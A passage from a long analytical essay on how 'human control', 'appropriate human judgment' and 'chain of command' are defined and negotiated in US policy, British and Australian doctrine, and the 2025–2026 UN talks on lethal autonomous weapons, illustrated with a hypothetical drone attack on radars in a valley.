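The point about existing law is stronger, because a commander who launches a weapon with no idea what it will hit is probably already breaking the law. But states disagree about what the law requires of a commander who has a rough idea. A new standard could settle that question, which the word "appropriate" leaves open.

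In March 2026, the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. "Care" also appears in the directive. "Good faith" emphasizes the commander's honesty. A brigade commander who sincerely believed that the drones could distinguish a weather radar from a military one would have acted in good faith, even if the belief was wrong.

Protecting officers in this way is reasonable, because it is unfair to judge them on facts that emerged only later. But an officer's sincere belief doesn't limit what the drones do, so the American proposal depends heavily on "care". A careful commander would at least have asked how the drones performed in tests with weather radars.

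### Judgment without the means to act

Judgment can be useless if the person can't act on it. For example, a few minutes after launch, the brigade commander might see on a video feed that a bus has stopped beside a radar. The commander might correctly conclude that the strike would now be unlawful, but if jamming blocks the order to call it off, the passengers will still die.

A defender of the American position could answer that the important judgment came earlier. The commander knew that the enemy might jam the signal, and could have chosen a shorter attack, closed the road or used another weapon. This answer is fair only as far as the commander could foresee events in the valley. It also relies on the commander being able to anticipate and limit the drones' effects, which is what the ICRC means by control.

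Judgment also takes time. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who are supposed to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mako and Al-Thani see advantages in the flexible American standard but share this worry. They think the standard may work in short, narrow engagements where operators can concentrate, but reports from Gaza suggest to them that oversight can become nominal when software produces thousands of targets.

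A Lieber Institute article recommends minimum review procedures, more explainable software, and tiers of control for high-risk functions. The tiers would bring back some of the fixed thresholds that the United States has opposed.

### Who decides what is appropriate?

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. One weakness is that "appropriate" sets no minimum. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

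Vague terms can be acceptable. The rule of proportionality, for example, forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, and "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". But a court can eventually rule on whether an attack caused excessive harm, whereas under the directive, senior Pentagon officials decide whether a weapon allows enough judgment. According to DefenseScoop, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

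Congress now gets somewhat more information. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress is due a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon must notify Congress when it waives the senior review. Over time, such reports could show what officials have accepted as appropriate.

### Two names for one position?

Heather Roff thinks the two sides disagree much less than they suppose. In December 2016, with support from Canada's defence department, she wrote a briefing paper for CCW delegates that compared "appropriate human judgment" with MHC. In her article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she repeats the conclusion that the two sides are "essentially saying the same thing".

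Her main evidence is the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which applies the duties of distinction and proportionality to persons, not weapons, because objects can't have legal duties. MHC rests on the same idea. She also matches these duties to the American concepts of positive and negative control.

In her view, neither standard requires physical control of the weapon, and it is illogical to prefer an unguided bomb to a more accurate autonomous system merely because a human pressed the button.

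The directive's technical demands support her, since they address all six requirements of MHC. But the two positions differ on the minimum, because Roff and Moyes wanted a new human order for each attack and control at the tactical level, and the directive requires neither. The week-long radar hunt across a province fails their standard, but it could satisfy the directive if the commander intended it and the tests had gone well.

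The United States did not accept "human control" in March 2026, though it would have lost nothing by doing so if the two phrases were interchangeable. Roff's account suggests one reason. She recalls that Moyes privately described MHC as a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate a binding prohibition of lethal autonomous weapons. A government that opposes a ban may want to avoid the vocabulary of the campaign for one, even when it agrees with much of the content.

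### A contract that refers to human control

The difference between the two terms matters in American contracts too. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. OpenAI's resulting agreement with the department referred to existing policy requirements for human control, according to Mako and Al-Thani's Lieber Institute article.

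The directive, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, never uses the phrase "human control". It uses "control" for senior officials' power over defence agencies, the steering of remotely operated platforms, and the controls that an operator handles.

The Department of Defense directive comes closest to requiring control in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may track and prioritise targets by itself, as long as the choice of which single targets or specific groups to attack remains under "operator control". The directive doesn't forbid weapons that lack this control, but it classifies them as autonomous, which usually means that senior officials must review them.

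If a contract limits a company's models only where policy requires human control, the limit could therefore be read in three ways. Read literally, it would restrict nothing under the directive, although another law or policy might still apply. A lawyer could instead tie it to the definition of semi-autonomous weapons, so that the model couldn't choose targets for those weapons, but the Pentagon could lift the restriction by having the weapon approved as autonomous. The most sensible reading is that "human control" loosely means "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive's tests and limits would then apply, but it sets no minimum level of judgment.

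On all three readings, the company gets no protection beyond what the policy already provides. Unless a contract specifies the version of the policy from a certain date, each yearly revision of the directive could change what the company has agreed to.

By contrast, Anthropic's safeguard banned use in fully autonomous weapons, whatever the department's policy required. Such terms may now be harder to obtain, because the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

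### What "authority" means in S. 4697

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. Its definitions do not include "authority", so the term's meaning comes from the role of the "designated commander", the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. This officer would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Authority in the bill therefore means command in the military sense, with a duty to exercise both judgment and control.

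The definition may identify the wrong person. The highest-ranking officer with authority over the forty drones is probably a general several levels above the brigade commander, and that general may never have heard of the valley. A general could answer for a whole class of engagements but could hardly judge each one. Roff and Moyes put human control at the tactical level to avoid this kind of distance between the person in control and the engagement.

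The bill's rules for weapons are stricter than the directive's. The directive requires designers to allow judgment, while Schiff's bill would require them to build systems that make the designated commander exercise it. A system couldn't expand its targets, area or time limit without explicit human authorisation, so the drones couldn't switch from the radars to missile launchers without it. The military would also have to keep records of target data, the system's logic and the operators' actions, which would help investigators find out whether anyone had exercised judgment.

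Under a further rule, an uncrewed weapon that loses communications must not select and engage targets unless an authorised operator has "previously selected" them. The rule is ambiguous because it covers individual targets, specific groups and general classes. If choosing "air-defence radars" before launch counts as selecting a class, the drones could go on hunting radars after the enemy jams their communications, but they would have to stop if an operator must have selected each radar.

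The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee. Two days later, the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which, according to Liang, mostly follows a rival bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would pass.

The Senate committee's draft would write the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that human operators be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene or stop them, and that fail-safe mechanisms make manual control possible. These requirements cover much of what diplomats mean by "control".

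## How did the chain of command enter the autonomous-weapons talks?

British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft required much more of an autonomous system than the American directive did. The system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and then able to take appropriate action to bring about the desired state. An officer would recognise this as a description of a good subordinate. The lieutenant who holds fire on the radar parked on the refugees' bridge understands higher-level intent. The forty drones only compare the signals they detect with the types of radar they are looking for. The American directive classes them as autonomous, but under British doctrine they would have been "automated", the term for systems that follow "a predefined set of rules" in response to their sensors.

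British officials said that no existing weapon was autonomous under their definition, according to *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an article in the Indian magazine Seminar. The definition excluded even weapons that hunt for targets alone, such as the Harpy. The officials also considered a sweeping ban premature, but a ban based on their definition would not have required Britain to give up any weapon, since it would have covered only machines that nobody could yet build. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the definition as "out of step" with how others understood autonomy.

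The line between automated and autonomous systems was also hard to draw. Under the doctrine, anyone who knew an automated system's rules was supposed to be able to foresee what it would do, but could foresee only the overall activity of an autonomous one. Yet a drone with the simple rule "strike any transmitter of this type" will behave differently depending on where the enemy parks the transmitters. Machine-learning systems fit neither category well, because nobody writes out their rules in advance and they may not understand orders either.

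The definition also had the perverse effect of classing machines that can't understand their orders as less worrying, even though they are more likely to destroy the radar on the bridge. Still, the doctrine raised a real question about how command changes when a machine can interpret an order instead of merely executing it. That question is less remote now that the Pentagon is paying for software that turns a commander's spoken intent into instructions for drones, although it's still debatable whether such software understands anything.

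Britain has since shifted its attention from what the machine understands to what people do. Kakko (2022) notes in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* that the British delegation was using the term "meaningful human involvement" by 2021. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Under this policy, the forty drones do raise the question of whether choosing the valley, the time limit and the type of target is enough involvement.

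### Australia's system of control

The GGE's chair in 2018, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, also wanted delegates to concentrate on people. He showed them a slide that placed human involvement at six points in a weapon's life. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists them:

- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
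- deployment, training, and command and control
- use and abort
- assessment after use

Command and control is only part of one point on this list, and "use and abort" comes separately.

Delegates had trouble agreeing on a name for what humans should do at these points. A table from the 2018 talks, which Kakko reproduces, lists four verbs (such as "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful") and eight nouns (including "control", "judgment", "supervision" and "involvement"). These combine into 192 phrases.

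Australia tried to get around the problem by describing what armed forces already do. It presented a working paper on its "system of control" at the GGE's March 2019 meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains the idea with a soldier's rifle. Many people control the shot before the soldier pulls the trigger. The government decides to buy the rifle, testers check that it performs as expected, and lawyers confirm that its expected use is legal. The soldier learns how to fire it and its limits, and orders restrict when and how he or she may fire.

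The Australian system has nine stages and may take decades to get from the first idea to a weapon in the field. It begins with the government's strategic priorities, which guide which weapons the military buys and the settings in which it might use them. Testing and a legal review come before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires a legal review of every new weapon. Rules of engagement and targeting directives then regulate the weapon's use. Finally, an evaluation after each action feeds lessons back to all the other stages.

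For the valley, this might mean that testers measure how often the drones mistake weather radars for military ones, and lawyers then approve the drones only for areas without weather stations. A targeting directive would list the areas that meet this condition, and the brigade commander would choose a valley from the list. If a drone hit a weather radar anyway, the evaluation should lead to a new test, a shorter list or both.

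This is control in the doctrinal sense, although closer to Pigeau and McCann's structures and processes than to the limited authority in Australia's own command doctrine. The rules of engagement regulate forces, as in the US Army's definition, and the evaluation provides feedback, as in the Marine Corps's. None of this requires a person to act on the weapon during an attack. Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, concludes that with the right design and limits, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

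Such a system can still prevent strikes that need fresh human judgment. Sanders gives the example of proportionality, where the value of a target changes with time, place and the state of the battle. If software can't assess these factors, programmers or commanders can block the weapon in advance from making strikes that depend on them. The paper's framework therefore allows strict limits, but it doesn't specify which ones a state must adopt.

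The difficult part is setting the standards. Testers can fire a rifle a thousand times and count how many bullets land close enough to the mark. For an autonomous weapon, they also have to decide how reliably it must recognise a target and how reliably it must abort when something else enters the area its warhead would damage. Limits set at one stage must also apply at every later stage, so the lawyers' condition about weather stations must reach the staff who write the targeting directive.

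Adding checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks misses one dangerous strike in ten. If the failures are independent, one dangerous strike in a thousand gets past all three. But if the testers, lawyers and planners all rely on the same test data, and that data included no weather radars, all three will miss the same strikes, and close to one in ten could get through.

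The layers can't always replace one another either. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites Australia's system of control as an example of an extensive one, then imagines a drone that normally confirms targets using its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, only the image recognition remains, and good testing years earlier does not restore the other two checks. Devitt thinks image recognition alone may not be enough to justify an attack, and that the drone may have to withdraw.

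Richard Moyes was more hostile. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), he complained that Britain and Australia were folding the issue into a broad system of bureaucratic mechanisms, "none of which actually answer the central questions". Sanders partly agrees. The system largely describes existing procedures, so armed forces can comply easily, but they can also adopt it without thinking about what autonomy changes. Everyone may assume that legal compliance is someone else's job. Sanders still considers the system a useful framework, provided that Australia adds specific standards and assigns responsibility for each.

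### "A responsible chain of human command and control"

The chain of command entered the GGE's agreed texts in August 2018, half a year before Australia presented its paper. The 2018 report listed ten "possible guiding principles". Under the third, states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system in accordance with international law, including by operating such systems within "a responsible chain of human command and control". In 2019 the GGE added a principle on human-machine interaction, bringing the total to eleven, and the chain-of-command principle became (d). The treaty's parties adopted the list that November.

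Other parts of the 2018 report suggest that this phrase was easy to accept because it required a chain of command without requiring that humans be able to stop a weapon. Delegates agreed that humans "must at all times remain accountable" for decisions on the use of force. They agreed only that responsibility "could extend" to human intervention in a weapon's operation, where possible or feasible.

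The same pattern appears in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Many delegations argued that meaningful human control was necessary. Some wanted direct control, while others pointed out that many existing weapons allow no live supervision. Some doubted that "human control" was a useful term because people interpreted it so differently. The chair recorded no shared understanding of human control, but did record the need to ensure that all weapons "continue to operate" within a responsible chain of human command and control, which implies that existing weapons already do.

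The eleven principles refer to human responsibility, human-machine interaction, and human command and control, but they never mention "human control" by itself. Kakko mistakenly writes that they explicitly state human control in two places, one of which is principle (d). The mistake is easy to make because the words "human" and "control" both appear, but "control" here is part of the military term "command and control".

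An ordinary army already has what the principle requires. Additional Protocol I had required a responsible command since 1977, and armies had chains of command long before that. An army that launches the forty drones on a brigade commander's order satisfies the principle, even if it sends them across a province for a week. The principle doesn't limit the area or duration of the attack or specify what the commander must know. It also can't require a working radio link throughout the attack, because many existing weapons would then violate it.

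The word "human" might mean that no machine may occupy a post in the chain of command. A program could then pass on a commander's orders but couldn't issue orders on its own authority. When jamming splits a force, as in the mosaic warfare study, software could assign 25 drones to a nearby captain only under a rule that a human commander had approved. Armies already work on this basis, but the principle would give other states a text to cite if one army stopped. A literal reading, with "control" in the doctrinal sense, is less plausible. It would require humans to regulate and coordinate the forces themselves, which would rule out software that pairs drones with targets. The delegates probably didn't intend this, since elsewhere in the 2018 report they repeated the requirement almost word for word without "human". The GGE's 2025 draft also omits the word.

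"Responsible" is also ambiguous. In Additional Protocol I, a responsible command is one that answers to a party to the conflict, whereas in everyday English a responsible person acts with care. Moyes also wanted to distinguish being accountable for an outcome from being reasonably responsible for it. If the army authorises drones with too much freedom, the brigade commander will have to answer for whatever they do, even though he or she couldn't have foreseen or prevented it. The chain of command is complete, so investigators can identify who is accountable, but that person had little influence on the result. Moyes feared that armies would gradually get used to this.

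He did see some value in the principle. It implies that gaps in accountability come from how people organise and authorise the use of weapons, not from the technology. A government that accepts the principle can't easily blame the software for an unlawful strike.

States could also accept the principle but place the important human decision at different points in the chain. According to Digital Watch, Russia maintained in March 2019 that the person who plans the operation decides whether and how to use an autonomous weapon. Other states held that control has to continue throughout the operation. The Canberra Working Group, an independent group of scholars and practitioners, stayed closer to the military view. In its *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, which grew out of a meeting in April 2019, the group treats command and control as the means by which states control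 the use of force, and expects autonomous weapons to fit into existing command arrangements.

### What France and Germany proposed to ban

France and Germany at first wanted a political declaration, a statement of principles without legal force. In 2019 they presented the GGE's eleven principles in this form through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states they led. Article 36 pointed out that this let them claim they had kept an earlier promise, although the principles hadn't changed. The accompanying text added another meaning of "control" by calling for future weapons to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". This phrase concerns whether governments hold the weapons, regardless of what humans do during an attack.

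The two governments later proposed that states ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Damien Cottier (2023), a Swiss member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, recommended a similar two-part solution in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, between an outright ban and no regulation.

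The Franco-German formula names human control and the chain of command separately, which counts against the claim that diplomats use one to mean the other. But the "and" between them makes the ban ambiguous, since it could cover weapons that lack either one or only weapons that lack both. On the broad reading, the ban would cover both a commander's attack with unpredictable drones and drones overseen only by a technician with a stop button. On the narrow reading, which the word "completely" favours, it would cover neither.

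French officials had military as well as humanitarian reasons for rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, a 2021 opinion from the defence ministry's ethics committee, supported France's decision to renounce them. The committee's first reason was that they would break the chain of command. It also argued that they would conflict with a constitutional principle about the free use of the armed forces, offer no assurance of compliance with humanitarian law, and violate French military ethics. It didn't want to extend this refusal to weapons with some autonomous functions. The official English version, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), lists advantages of autonomy, including a faster pace of operations, a lower risk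 of error and better protection for soldiers.

Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody controls. Australia had already argued that such weapons have no military utility, in a November 2018 statement to the treaty's parties (the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). On the narrow reading, the ban would therefore mostly prohibit weapons that armies already avoid.

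A ban could still be worth having. *Convergence* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, found that all European states accepted some "red line" beyond which more autonomy was unacceptable, and a ban would put part of that line into law. A ban is also easier to agree on before anyone has a reason to break it. For example, an army that expects the enemy to jam its headquarters might one day be tempted to let a swarm choose its own missions for weeks, with no officer able to direct it.

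On the narrow reading, the forty drones would belong to the group that states regulate, because an officer ordered the attack and set its limits. Whether they could be used in the valley would then depend on rules about what the officer must know, how large an area the drones may search, and whether anyone must be able to call them back.

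## Why did the Geneva text of 2026 change to "control and human judgment"?

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" because the earlier wording could not win consensus. Several delegations had told him that putting "human" directly before "control" made the text ambiguous. In the new wording, "human" describes only "judgment". To reassure states that wanted control to be human too, he added a sentence under which human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". He presented the two changes as a package deal on 1 September 2026, according to the transcripts of the group's meetings, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

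Speech-recognition software produced these unofficial transcripts, so paraphrasing them is safer than quoting them. In one, Human Rights Watch seems to say "target admission parameters", where its written statement has "target and mission parameters". The written statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026) confirms the speech's main recommendation, which was to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

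### From the December draft to the final report

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in three places. Under the draft, such judgement and control was a condition for keeping the weapons' use and effects within international law, and states should ensure it through five measures and maintain it across a weapon's life cycle. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, noted in January that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that didn't allow for it. The chair hoped to send a finished text to the Review Conference in November and urged delegations not to suggest new ideas.

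"Context-appropriate" was the first part of the phrase to be removed. The United States had raised concerns about it and was willing to spell out what the term meant. By September, a separate paragraph listed factors to consider, including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. Cuba wanted "context-appropriate" back, but the campaign Stop Killer Robots was glad that the text no longer referred to an "appropriate level" of judgment and control. It argued that the level should always be sufficient and that only the measures for achieving it should vary.

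The table follows the phrase from the December draft to the adopted report.

| Version | Paragraph | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraph 6 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Draft final report of 7 July 2026 | 36 | "Human judgment and control", with a statement that this does not imply constant direct human control |
| Chair's suggestions, debated on 1 September | 36 | "Control and human judgment", with the new sentence on direct and indirect control |
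| Revised draft of 3 September | 35 | "Control and human judgment" |
| Final report of 4 September | Conclusions, subsection A | "Control and human judgment" |

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Its paragraph numbers differ from those in the drafts, partly because the chair removed a paragraph before 3 September, which covered making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye on the last evening cited paragraph 36(d) on changes to a weapon's mission, paragraph 37 on legal reviews and paragraph 46(a) on what the Review Conference should do. The rule on changing the mission had been numbered 38(c) in the debate three days earlier.

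### Who or what does the controlling?

Britain made the military case for the new word order. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September, its delegate said the phrase better reflected how states control their armed forces and the capabilities those forces use. Human mechanisms were only one part of this control. In the British account, a person first judges whether an attack's expected effects would be lawful, and "measures of control" then put that judgment into practice. These measures can apply to the weapon, the way it is used, or the surroundings in which it is used. In the valley, they could include a time limit, a roadblock, and software that turns a drone back at the ridge. Britain was therefore using "control" much as the US Army does, to mean the regulation of forces.

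The American delegation said the group had never agreed on the term "human control". It also pointed out that weapons have for decades contained automated measures of control, which carry out human judgments about what the law requires. A sea mine that makes itself harmless after a set time would be an example. In this sense, a mechanism can control a weapon as long as a person has decided what the mechanism should do.

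Israel objected to the old phrase, "human judgment and control", because if read as a single concept it could suggest that a human must control the system throughout its operation. Israel rejected that requirement and wanted to allow for judgment that people exercise through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Its objection depends on the narrowest sense of "control", in which someone acts on the weapon while it operates.

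Pakistan had the opposite fear. If the text attached "human" to judgment but not to control, readers might conclude that a system could apply the control, or that a machine could control itself. Pakistan argued that only people limit the area and duration of an attack, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Portugal similarly worried that the phrase might allow control without a human in the loop. Peru would accept the new order, but not any wording that suggested control by the system itself.

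Later that afternoon, Finland used "control" in almost the way Pakistan feared. Its delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Humans also lose direct control of an autonomous weapon at that point, but its onboard intelligence and "self-control" could still abort the attack. For instance, a drone that had lost its radio link might recognise a bus beside the radar and turn away two seconds before impact.

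A drone that turns away when it recognises a bus could save lives, and a rule that discouraged this function would be hard to defend. But no human makes the decision to turn away. People contribute earlier, by choosing, testing and authorising the software, and Pakistan could count that work as human control. If "control" meant only the last-second manoeuvre, however, the drone would be controlling itself.

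Belgium accepted that control could be indirect, but not that it could be merely technical, procedural or systemic, detached from human judgment. It reminded the group that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for delegations that had wanted "meaningful human control", and Sweden made the same point. For these states, changing the order to "control and human judgment" was another concession.

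### Which comes first, judgment or control?

Egypt thought the order of the words would affect how states applied them. Judgment determines whether an attack complies with the law, and control puts that decision into effect. With control first, a state might declare a system compliant because its technical controls worked, and treat human judgment as an afterthought. Sri Lanka added that liability for war crimes depends on what a person intended and knew, so if control becomes purely technical, it is harder to hold a commander responsible for a software failure.

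Japan agreed that judgment comes before control, yet supported putting "control" first in the text. A state can therefore accept the new phrase without believing that control comes first in practice. A commander still has to judge the attack on the radars before choosing a time limit. The missing "human" before "control" is a bigger problem than the word order, because it leaves open who or what may exercise control.

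China, by contrast, considered judgment to be part of the control that humans exercise over weapons, so it wanted human control at the core of the paragraph. As a compromise, it supported returning to "human judgment and control". But it also wanted to keep the assurance that control need not be constant, and it opposed some of the detailed limits on operations. China therefore insisted on human control as a principle but asked for considerable freedom in applying it.

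Norway gave three reasons for emphasising human control. It kept people central to the use of force as machines took over more tasks. It made clear that people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts. And it required that people be able to act on their judgments by directing and limiting what the weapon does. Norway preferred the old wording but would accept the new one if the surrounding paragraphs kept these points.

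Whether the forty drones are under human control depends on what "control" means. Suppose a commander sends them into the valley for ten minutes to attack air-defence radars. They have passed tests and can abort a strike if they detect civilians, but nobody can contact them after launch. The table applies each delegation's reasoning to this case.

| Delegation | Meaning of "control" its argument needs | Are the drones under control in this sense? |
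|---|---|---|
| Britain | Regulating forces, weapons and the conditions of their use | Yes, if the measures carry out the commander's judgment |
| United States | Human or automated measures that carry out human judgments | Yes, if the software keeps to its limits |
| Israel | Continuous human control, which it does not want to require | No |
| Pakistan | Limits that people set, and an ability to act on the weapon | Only in part, because nobody can deactivate them |
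| Belgium | Human activity joined to meaningful judgment | It depends on how well the commander understands the drones |
| Finland | Human control up to a point of no return, then the weapon's own ability to abort | Yes |
| Norway | The ability to apply a judgment whenever the law requires one | Only if nothing requires a new judgment during the flight |
| China | Human control that includes judgment but need not be constant | Probably |
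| Sri Lanka | Human supervision in real time | No |
| Singapore | Constant human control, which it considers unworkable for autonomous weapons | No |
| ICRC | Human control over the weapon's effects | Yes, if the commander can anticipate, direct and limit them |

Israel and Sri Lanka would reach the same answer for opposite reasons, since Sri Lanka wanted the real-time control that Israel was trying to keep out of the text. Singapore objected to a counter-proposal from Ireland because it thought the proposal would impose constant control.

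### Direct and indirect control

The compromise depended largely on the words "directly or indirectly", which cover both acting on a weapon while it operates and limiting its effects by other means. Canada explained that either kind of control could be appropriate, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Human judgment would determine how much control was needed and in what form.

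The Czech delegation gave the fullest account of indirect control. People could exercise it by defining a system's purpose, the targets it may attack, its geographical and time limits, and the conditions for starting and stopping. They could exercise judgment during legal review and testing as well as before an attack. In the Czech view, a machine may classify objects, but a human must assess the legal conditions for attacking a category of targets and decide to use the system in a particular operation. The human could not leave that legal assessment to another autonomous system.

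Others worried that indirect control could become too weak. Bangladesh didn't want human involvement to be merely remote or procedural. Nigeria asked for language that would exclude nominal or ineffective involvement. Sri Lanka saw "indirect" as a loophole that could let machines carry out attacks without real-time supervision, although it recognised the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

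The ICRC again asked for control over a weapon's effects. It wanted to rule out the systems that are hardest to control and restrict the rest. It read the draft's clause on legal assessment as putting human judgment into practice, and the clauses on operational limits, changes to the mission and deactivation as putting control into practice. It considered these clauses a minimum that states should not treat as optional.

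Indirect control can continue after launch. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, noted that people are likely to take measures both before and during an attack, and proposed replacing "or" with "and/or" in some versions of the text. In the valley, soldiers could keep a road closed while the drones were flying. They wouldn't be acting on the drones, but they could still reduce the danger to civilians if a crowd approached. By contrast, a time limit in the drones' software needs no further human action once someone has set it.

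### Is a decision before launch enough?

Under the chair's new sentence, human beings would exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. He wanted this requirement to ensure that people made the legal judgment, especially when their control was indirect. But states on both sides of the dispute criticized the condition.

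The United States agreed that the law requires people to make certain judgments in good faith, but not that it requires a specific determination of legal compliance. Israel thought readers might take the condition to require a human determination for every use, which would conflict with the idea of indirect control. Russia asked who would decide whether someone had predicted the effects correctly. It proposed deleting the condition and stating only that people exercise control in accordance with the law.

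Pakistan thought the condition was too weak, because "provided" might imply that making the determination was enough. A state could then satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. The determination would replace control instead of being the reason for it. New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Brazil and Ecuador also resisted the idea that a prior assessment was always sufficient.

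Ireland proposed an alternative that accepted the inversion and the statement that control need not be constant or direct. But it required people to retain the judgment needed to determine that the effects would comply with the law, and the capacity to act on that judgment throughout the system's operation. Ireland didn't want a single decision before activation to replace human judgment indefinitely.

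Its concern was the time between the decision and the use of force. If each hour brings a 2% chance of a change near a given radar that would make the commander's legal assessment wrong, the chance of such a change is about 0.3% over ten minutes but about 97% over a week of continuous searching. An assessment made just as carefully for the week-long search would be a poor guide by the end of it.

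Singapore objected that acting on a judgment throughout the operation seemed to mean constant human control, which contradicted the notion of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. Germany and Finland suggested removing "throughout the operation of the system" for similar reasons. South Korea wanted more time to understand the idea of retaining a capacity.

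Norway told Singapore that if the law required a judgment at a particular moment, a person had to be able to apply the result at that moment. It didn't read the proposal as requiring someone to control the weapon all the time. Norway also wanted the text to mention reassessment when circumstances change, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians.

This reading makes the Irish proposal workable for short defensive engagements. A ship's crew could decide beforehand which incoming missiles its guns may shoot down, without approving each shot. A long search would also need a safeguard, such as a working radio link or a time limit after which the weapons return for new orders. The difficult case is an unforeseen change while the weapons are out of contact. Norway's principle would then count against an attack that the commander could not stop, even if the original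 decision was careful.

As a partial concession, the United States proposed adding measures, where feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. Pakistan thought the two sides were closer than they seemed but identified a remaining difference between care, which is a standard for a person's conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who diligently checked the forecast, the map and the test results would have taken care, but might still be unable to recall the drones.

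### Required measures or examples?

States also disagreed about whether the measures of control were obligations. Egypt wanted the text to name states as responsible and to use "shall" or "should ensure". Bangladesh feared that permissive wording would turn safeguards into options. South Korea, Australia, India and the Czech Republic regarded the measures as examples, because different operations require different precautions. Israel wanted the introduction to say that measures "can include, where appropriate", the listed items.

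The chair's version introduced the list of measures with "include inter alia" and avoided "must" and "should". Norway called this clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and Pakistan was prepared to keep the wording on that basis. The wording helped the negotiations, but an officer would still have to consult another rule to find out whether a missing time limit made an attack unlawful.

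The United States distinguished measures that are always necessary from those that depend on circumstances. In its view, the law on attacks always requires a responsible chain of command and control, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. Feasibility affects how thorough these steps are but doesn't remove the need for them. Deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation, however, is sometimes not feasible.

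The December draft also limited the number of engagements a system could undertake autonomously. The chair left this limit out of the suggestions that delegations debated on 1 September, reasoning that the text already referred to the scale of an operation. Ireland, Norway, Egypt, Nigeria and Portugal wanted it back. Norway argued that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of engagements was a practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with its commanders' judgment and intent. Egypt valued the limit because others could verify it.

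Türkiye replied that such numbers mean little in coordinated operations with many platforms, and Czechia noted that a defensive system may need many engagements in a short time. Italy feared that the limit would encourage armies to use more systems. For example, if each system could make ten strikes, an army could use four of them to make forty. A limit for the whole attack would prevent this by requiring a new order after, say, ten strikes in total. Such a limit would work less well against a barrage of incoming missiles, where waiting for permission could leave people unprotected.

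On 3 September, a revised draft added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on factors to consider. Sri Lanka asked the chair to delete them, according to that day's United Nations transcript. It feared that armies would call human monitoring infeasible in intense fighting and so turn a legal duty into an operational preference. Stop Killer Robots also worried that states would treat the measures as options to choose from.

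### The chain of command

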